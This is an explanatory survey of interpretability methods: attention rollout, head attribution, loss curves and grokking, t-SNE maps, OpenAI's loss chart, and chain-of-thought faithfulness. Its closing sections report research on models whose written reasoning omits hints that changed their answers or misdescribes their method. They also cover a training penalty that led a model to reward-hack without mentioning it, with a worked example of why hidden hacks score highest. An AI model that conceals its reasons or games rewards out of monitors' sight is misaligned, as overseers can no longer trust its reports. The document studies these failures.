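Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation between attention and importance was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass through them. Raw weights did almost as well in the first layer (0.69), before much information had mixed between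 words.

The improvement did not carry over to a larger model trained to classify sentiment. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention weights and 0.13 for rollout, both too weak to be of much use.

Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in today's language models. In the two-token example, the first token's share rises with every layer and approaches 100%, whatever the token means. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias in any model that cannot attend to later tokens, and attention sinks make it worse. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation describes, not for the exact changes in the model's vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes another limitation, which is that rollout does not depend on which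 answer is being explained. If an inspection model finds a scratch and a dent about equally likely, rollout produces the same map for both.

*Noiser* (2025) compares ten interpretability methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On one task, last-layer attention had an average faithfulness score of 0.47 and attention rollout 0.48, while covering up words and measuring the effect scored 3.01. The paper's own method, which adds noise to the input, scored 5.07. These averages are probably not exact, because the results list identical scores for two Gemma models under eight of the ten methods. Even so, attention was well behind on most of the models.

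### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads may be part of the problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a report of an American football game and has to find a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. An average would give all of these heads equal weight.

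Their method, AT2, instead learns how much to rely on each head. It gives every passage s the score

Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives the passage and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, the researchers remove random passages, as ContextCite does, but from a set of training examples, and choose the values that best predict the effects. For a new question, they only need to read off the attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove passages afresh for every answer and was several times faster. Deleting the passages it marked as unimportant also improved the models' answers to questions that draw on several documents.

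This is a good use of attention, but the evidence that a passage matters comes from the removals. The attention weights predict what further removals would show, with less computation than running them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about pictures, with one number for each head, or 1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The method learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so its predictions may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users would often most want to trace.

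### Attention in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and attention seems a natural way to find out which steps the answer draws on. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The models attended substantially to their reasoning when they wrote their answers.

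Some of this attention means little. One head in the first layer appeared to focus on the reasoning but spread its attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. If the reasoning takes up 80% of a text, a head that attends evenly to everything gives it 80% of its attention. The attention of certain heads in the middle layers seemed more meaningful. As the answer progressed, it moved through the reasoning in order and often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model recognises these words as the start of a check or a different solution. But an answer usually restates the solution in the same order, so a head that merely matched similar passages might produce much the same pattern. However, the middle-layer heads overlapped very little with known retrieval heads or with induction heads, which continue repeated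 sequences.

Besides examining the attention maps, Zhang and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at key words in the reasoning and found that this could flip the answer. This confirms that the answer depends on the reasoning, but it provides less support for their interpretation of the diagonals, which still rests mostly on the diagonals' appearance.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for individual sentences that guide the rest of a model's reasoning. In 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by another model based on R1, they found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" attended mostly to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result, and little to routine calculation.

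The researchers tested whether the favoured sentences mattered by having the model restart its reasoning from each sentence 100 times and comparing the results with and without that sentence. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first settled on 20, then proposed converting the number to decimal as a check, which led to the correct answer of 19. The restarts showed that this proposal was the turning point. Over all 20 solutions, though, the attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets.

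Bogdan and colleagues also switched heads off. The model normally solved 64% of a set of problems. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, reduced this to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads, mostly chosen at random from the same layers, reduced it to 37%. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than most heads, but the difference is modest and was clear only when the researchers disabled over a quarter of all heads.

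Researchers can also copy a head's output from one run into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) does this for selected heads on 32 arithmetic word problems, copying from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. In one case, the probability of the answer rose from 20.6% to 54.5%. This is direct evidence that the heads' outputs can affect the answer. But a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so the result does not show that a heat map of those weights would have revealed the heads' importance.

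*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses attention to improve training. It describes a recurring pattern in which a model first attends to distant parts of the text and then produces an "anchor" token that later steps keep attending to. Giving these tokens extra reward during training consistently improved performance on reasoning tasks. These gains are a good reason to use the measure, but they do not establish that the tokens organise the model's reasoning in the way the paper suggests. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, a program's highlights help people make better decisions without reflecting how the program works, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

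## What can be seen by watching a neural network train?

Attention weights show part of what a finished network computes on one text. Researchers can also watch a network as it trains. Training software usually plots the loss during training, and this loss curve is often the only part of training people look at for days or weeks.

### Reading the level and slope of a loss curve

For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability p that the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of p. It does the same for each of the N tokens in a text and averages the results:

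L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, one at 25% adds 1.39, and one at 100% adds nothing. The loss averaged over the first two tokens is 1.04. Researchers sometimes report the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.8, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.8 tokens.

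The level of the loss curve depends on the text as well as the model. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than poetry, and no model can reach zero loss on text that could reasonably continue in several ways. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text. The slope shows how quickly the predictions are improving. A flat stretch may mean that the network has little left to learn from its data, or that the training program is changing the weights by too much at each step. In the second case, the loss often drops abruptly when the steps are made smaller.

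Researchers usually plot a network's loss on its training examples alongside its loss on examples they held back from training. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network is probably memorising the training examples.

The tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* warns that a bump in the loss curve can have very different causes. The loss may rise because a batch of training data is gibberish, or because the model is developing in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The curve alone doesn't show which. The tutorial recommends following the scientific method by forming a hypothesis about the bump and collecting data to test it.

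### The bump that induction heads make

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) examines a small bump in the loss curves of transformers. The researchers trained transformers of several sizes and saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive moments of its training. The bump appeared early in training in every model with at least two layers. The loss curve had been getting flatter, as loss curves do, but at the bump it briefly became steeper again.

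To find out what had changed, the researchers compared each model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well should do better on the later token. The difference was less than 0.15 before the bump and about 0.4 after it, which means that after the bump the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

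Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, formed during the same short period. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later the word "Mrs" appears again. A head in an earlier layer has already copied some information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dalloway" contains a trace of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that trace to attend to "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to write it again.

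This mechanism needs heads in two successive layers, and one-layer models had no bump. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. With this alteration, one-layer models went through the same change, and deeper models went through it earlier than before. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models was weaker, because it was mainly that the two changes happened together.

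The loss curve was useful here because it showed the researchers when to look. They could not have predicted what they would find from the curve alone, since nothing in it suggests repeated names.

### Grokking and the progress that the curve hid

In other cases the curve stays flat while the network is changing a lot. Power and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme example in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. On one task, a network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but took almost a million to do as well on the missing entries. Most people would have stopped training long before then, reasonably assuming that the network had memorised the table and would learn nothing more.

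In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that behaved this way. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

They found that the trained network treats numbers as angles on a circle, which suits arithmetic that goes round and round. It uses sines and cosines to add the angles of the two inputs a and b, then gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

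Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the sum is 5 if all five terms count equally. For an answer that is off by one, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the sum is about −2. A single value of k would separate the right answer from some wrong ones only narrowly, but no wrong answer does well on all five.

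Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the checkpoints and measured how far this method had developed. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and recalculated the loss on the training questions, which would hardly rise if the network had only memorised the answers. They also removed everything except the five frequencies, to see how well the new method worked by itself.

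The network had memorised its training questions after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. For the next 8,000 epochs, its loss stayed near zero on the training questions and high on the held-out questions. Both internal measures changed steadily during this time. Removing the five frequencies harmed performance more and more, and the output that kept only those frequencies improved. The held-out loss fell sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs. By then the network had largely learned the new method, and the training penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers that had been interfering with that method.

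So the jump in the visible curve came near the end of the learning. But nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump while this network was training, because the measures depend on frequencies that the researchers found by analyzing the inside of the finished network. A different network might use other frequencies or another method.

The tutorial tries two less laborious approaches on the same addition problem, neither of which requires explaining the mechanism. One applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to the network's loss on each of many held-out questions. If a network learned half its data and then the other half, its path on a chart of these directions would run one way and then turn. In the tutorial's run, the path turned exactly when the network began to generalise.

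The other approach fits a hidden Markov model to simple statistics about the weights, such as their average size and spread. It assumes that training passes through a few unseen states, each of which tends to produce certain statistics, and finds the states that best account for the recorded sequence. Without using the loss, the model divided training into three phases that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and the final settling. This is encouraging, but the answer for this example was already known, and the same phases are visible in the loss curves. The method can show when the weights change, but not that the network has started to add angles.

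### Sudden jumps that come from the score

Some sudden jumps in performance have less to do with the network than with how researchers score its answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) made this argument in response to reports that language models suddenly gained abilities, such as adding long numbers, once they reached a certain size. The argument concerns models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to one model at different points in its training.

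Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Share of ten-token answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Across the last four rows, accuracy on each token rises in equal steps from 0.80 to 0.95, while the share of perfect answers rises from about 0.11 to 0.60. A model in the top row already gets half the tokens right, but it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and on a chart of test scores it would appear to have learned nothing.

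Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tests, came from two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gave credit only if the model gave the highest probability to the right option. The multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options. A probability of 30% for the right option is enough if three wrong options have about 23% each, but not if one of them has 50%.

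This is a strong argument against inferring a sudden internal change from a sudden rise in a test score. The rise still matters to someone who needs a correct sum, because nine correct digits out of ten are no use to them, and for them the model goes from useless to useful over a short stretch of training. The argument also doesn't explain grokking, where the held-out loss falls sharply too. The loss improves with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause of that sharp fall.

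Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that a smooth overall curve often hides sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual examples. If a model learns a thousand facts abruptly, but each at a different time, the average loss will decline gradually.

### Maps of what a network represents

A loss curve shows only one number at each step of training. To see more, researchers often draw a two-dimensional map of the network's representations. A representation is the list of numbers, sometimes hundreds long, that a layer produces for an input. The best-known mapping method, t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours.

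The program first turns the original distances into probabilities. For point i, the weight of a possible neighbour j is

exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the program divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. It chooses σᵢ separately for every point, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, which also goes by the name of perplexity. The program averages the probabilities in the two directions to get a single value pᵢⱼ for each pair, scaled so that all pairs together add up to 1.

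The program then places the points on the page and calculates a similar probability qᵢⱼ from the distances Dᵢⱼ between them there, using the weight 1/(1 + Dᵢⱼ²). If p is larger than q, the two points are too far apart, so the program moves them closer, and if q is larger, it pushes them apart. It repeats this until the points settle, much as a network layout does.

The size of a cluster means so little because of how σ is chosen. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, the program uses a σ ten times as large for it, so the ratio d/σ and the probabilities are the same in both. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots this example, and the two clusters look about equally large.

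The gaps between clusters are unreliable for a related reason. The weight is about 0.000004 at a distance of 5σ and practically zero at 50σ, so the program has almost no information about which cluster is farther away. In another example, one of three clusters was much farther off than the other two were from each other. With 50 points in each cluster, a perplexity of 50 gave a good picture of this, while lower values placed the clusters about equally far apart. With 200 points in each, none of the settings tested worked. Random points also formed convincing clusters when the perplexity was very low.

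These programs are closely related to the network layouts in Gephi. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, by Böhm and colleagues, shows this by multiplying the attraction in t-SNE by a constant. On a set of handwritten digits, multiplying it by about 4 gave a map much like that of UMAP, a newer method, and multiplying it by about 30 gave one much like that of Gephi's ForceAtlas2. UMAP has weaker repulsion because it repels each point from a small random sample of the others rather than from all of them. Stronger repulsion tends to break the data into separate islands, and stronger attraction brings out continuous shapes, such as gradual transitions between types. A reader who sees islands on a map of a network's representations therefore needs to know which program drew it before concluding that the network sorts its inputs into distinct categories.

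### Why a moving map needs fixed axes

To follow training, researchers have to draw such a map for many checkpoints and compare them. A point can move between maps because the network changed or because the mapping program arranged the points differently, so researchers need to distinguish the two causes.

In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and mapped its outputs after every epoch. The network was fairly stable by epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different maps from one epoch to the next until training ended. In both methods, the position of each point depends on all the others, so a small change in a few points can rearrange the whole map. A version of t-SNE that discourages movement between frames reduces this instability but keeps the method's other distortions.

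The three researchers preferred linear projections. A digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit, and a linear projection assigns each output a fixed arrow v on the page. The position of an image is

x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₁₀v₁₀

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the network's probabilities for the ten digits. An image that the network considers equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 lies halfway between the tips of those two arrows. If the network becomes certain that it is a 7, the point travels in a straight line to the tip of the 7 arrow, and no other point moves. The viewer can work backwards from the movement to the change in the network's output.

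A flat plot can show only two of the data's ten dimensions at once, so points that differ in the other eight may overlap. The Grand Tour, a technique from the 1980s, slowly rotates the data so that the viewer eventually sees it from every side. It showed that the network abruptly learned to recognise the digit 1 at about epoch 14 and the digit 7 at about epoch 21. The average loss also drops at these moments, but its curve doesn't show which digit caused the drop.

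This works well for ten outputs. A hidden layer with thousands of dimensions would be much harder to watch, because any one view would show only a tiny part of the variation, and few viewers would have the patience to watch the rest. Although a linear projection is more faithful to the data than t-SNE, it can leave groups overlapping that t-SNE would have separated.

### Following mistakes and image parts through training

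Newer tools track a few quantities that people can name instead of mapping every input. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, draw a network's mistakes as a graph. Each node is a class of image, such as "oak tree" or "shark", and the link from one class to another shows how often the classifier mistakes images of the first for the second. To see inside the network, they train simple linear classifiers to predict the class from the outputs of a hidden layer, for different layers and at different points in training.

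Early in training, the network put most of the images it misclassified into a few classes. The order of the training images and the starting weights influenced these early predictions. Later, the mistakes became more sensible, and the network mostly confused animals with other animals and trees with other trees. Some odd associations revealed problems in the data. The network confused flatfish with men, perhaps because people like to be photographed with their catch, and it told tree species apart partly by their seasonal colours. These findings are similar to Google's dumbbells with arms attached, and they would not have been visible in the total error rate.

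The method finds groups by maximising modularity, which can produce clusters even in a plain grid, so a group is better evidence when it also makes sense for other reasons. The researchers added the linear classifiers, and a classifier may be able to extract a distinction from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, track which parts of images a network relies on as it trains. Their program sorts small patches of the training images into 32 types, called prototypes. At each checkpoint, it uses saliency maps to estimate how much the network relies on each prototype, then relates changes in this reliance to changes in the network's confidence in each class. When learning to recognize the digit 7, the network first learned to rule out 2 and 6. A 6 was easy to exclude because it lacks both the horizontal stroke at the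 top of a 7 and the diagonal one below. The network took much longer to distinguish 7 from 1 and 9, which have more in common with it.

This is more informative than a falling loss curve, and it led to a modest practical gain. By altering images that contained ambiguous prototypes and training the network a little more, the researchers reduced the number of images confused between the most confused classes by about 5 for digits and 23 for a set of small photographs. But the program finds only that reliance on a stroke and confidence in a digit changed together, so the researchers describe it as assigning responsibility, not causality. The program also sorts the patches by how the finished network represents them, so it could easily miss a feature that an early version of the network relied on and later dropped.

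### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders can see much less of how the largest networks train, because companies rarely publish their loss curves, let alone checkpoints. OpenAI's chief scientist made a partial exception in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of successive OpenAI base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. He proposed that companies use this figure as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards.

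*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses a chart that looks like a loss curve. Each point, however, is a separate, finished base model, and the horizontal axis shows dates instead of training steps. The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

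The exact ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR later put it at between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The measurement might also account for part of the contrast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that the figures do not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 100, splitting it into 100 tokens gives an average loss of 1 per token, while splitting it into 80 longer tokens gives 1.25, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it came too early to produce the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher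 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small.

If the break is real, its cause is still unknown. AI may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in the post *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, ordinary improvements had built up behind a technical problem and arrived together when the company solved it. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that it should be the default until someone offers a better explanation. Either cause would produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one, so more careful line-fitting can't distinguish between them.

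Outsiders can more easily check how much the curve shows about capability, because they can test the released models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to the proposal, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka is fascinated that loss still tracks perceived performance so well. But the match is loose in both directions. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and the base model's loss doesn't reflect this stage at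 all.

In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that two indexes of capability, one of them METR's own, showed no matching change in trend. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this skill can raise test scores without much change in the loss. This fits Ivanov's findings on open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

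Even where loss is correlated with capability, it doesn't indicate which abilities the network has at a given loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A 0.1 drop in loss could come from slightly better predictions across all the text or from one new skill that matters in a tenth of it.

Olsson and colleagues could connect a bump to induction heads because they had the checkpoints, could change the architecture, and could switch heads off. Outsiders can do none of this with OpenAI's models and have only one number for each. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. But the chart would look the same for almost any way the models might compute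 their predictions. Pachocki, who wants the industry to watch this number closely, describes training a predictor on a vast body of data as a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than building software from separate techniques.

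## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Today's language models write text step by step before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is far easier to read than a loss curve. If a model works out 47 × 86 by writing that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the total is 4,042, anyone who can multiply can check it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies already monitor such text for signs of misbehaviour, although nobody can yet reliably predict which kinds a monitor will catch.

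Written reasoning is also more closely connected to the answer than an explanation the model gives afterwards. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing the next token. But each token it writes becomes input for the later ones, so it can use the text as scratch paper. When it adds 3,760 and 282, it can take both numbers from what it has already written.

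People who rely on a model's written reasoning may be assuming that the text is part of the computation, so that different steps could have led to a different answer. They may also be assuming that the text includes everything important that influenced the answer. Suppose the model first got 4,032, then rechecked its work because the user had mentioned expecting 4,042, and found a mistake. The written steps would be part of the computation, but if they left out the user's remark, a reader would not learn why the model rechecked its work.

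A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted a model's reasoning from different sentences, they found that a single proposal to check the result could lead to the right answer. But *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared passages of reasoning in which a model had reached opposite answers to the same question, and found that the steps were usually very similar. Only the model's final reason for its answer changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. If nearly the same steps can come before either answer, a reader can learn little from them about why the model chose the answer it did.

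### The hint experiment

To test whether written reasoning is complete, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. The usual method is to supply the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, and calculate

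rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, on models prompted to write out their steps. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the prompts, for instance by having a supposed expert suggest an answer or by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

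Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, also often leave out what changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two such models. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

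Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions from a general-knowledge test and a graduate-level science test. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

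It also varied with the hint. Young used a second method as well, which counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and passed the remaining cases to three other models:

| What the hint told the model | Rate by Claude's judgement | Rate by keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
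| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the first position. It changed few answers and added no text for the keyword search to find, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the methods use different standards. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's belief, while Claude judged whether the answer depended on it. A model can mention that a professor favours option B and then argue for B on other grounds. A reader will then know that the hint was there but may badly underestimate how much it affected the answer.

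Such differences make it risky to compare rates between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in 2025, but the increase doesn't show that its reasoning became more complete. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about the stolen answer included an instruction to use it. Young also thinks that the judge may have applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

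The experiment also can't establish that the hint caused any particular switch. Rewording a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer, so a few models may have switched for unrelated reasons, and their reasoning would then be accurate in not attributing the switch to the hint. This probably makes the measured rates somewhat too low, but it can hardly explain why the same model acknowledges some hints much more often than others. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor hint only 24.2%.

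Models may also be more likely to acknowledge harmful hints than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model discusses a wrong hint because it conflicts with the other steps, while a right one fits in without comment. If so, the hint experiments, which mostly use wrong answers, may make written reasoning look more complete than it usually is.

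Final answers reveal much less about what influenced a model than the reasoning before them does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Young, who found a similar gap, suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that their instructions were to select one option, which they could do without describing how they chose.

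### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint experiments check whether a model's written reasoning mentions one known influence on its answer. To compare the whole account with how the model reached the answer, researchers have to examine its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a partial replacement for the model that used more readable features in place of neurons, then traced which features contributed to an answer.

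When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When the researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. They traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Claude's explanation was plausible and its arithmetic was correct, but it was not faithful, because it didn't describe those paths.

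Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations in its training text, but it learns to add by having its weights adjusted until its predictions improve. Nothing in this process requires its explanation to match its method. The game-playing system Lipton discusses had a similar weakness, because it learned its explanations from human players.

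Claude gave this account after it had answered, so the account could not have been part of the calculation. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar problems in reasoning written before an answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64 active inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt hinted at the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead there. It still wrote the steps in the usual order, so a reader could not have told that it had worked backwards.

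The evidence for the two addition paths is fairly strong. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. It is less certain that Claude didn't calculate the cosine, because the method captures only part of what the model does and may not have captured that calculation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples show that a model's written account of its method can be wrong, but not how often.

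### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that prints the results a test expects without calculating them.

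Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the hacking-related terms would have thought that hacking was declining.

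This was one small run, separate from the training of any released model. Google also did a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Penalizing reasoning that reveals a hack could train a model to hack without mentioning it. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests and loses 0.8 points if the reasoning reveals a hack. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time and hacks always pass. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, an open hack 0.2 and a silent hack 1. The penalty makes honest attempts score higher than open hacks, as its designers would have intended. But silent hacks score highest, and training strengthens whatever earns the most points. This can happen without the model planning to deceive its developers.

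The penalty also makes reasoning that doesn't mention hacking weaker evidence of an honest solution. Suppose 20% of solutions are hacks, and the honest ones never mention hacking. At the start of Google's run, about 2.7% of the solutions that didn't mention hacking would have been hacks. By the end, about 8.3% would have been, even if the total number of hacks had stayed the same. Peixoto's network maps, which pull groups apart on purpose, have a similar limitation.

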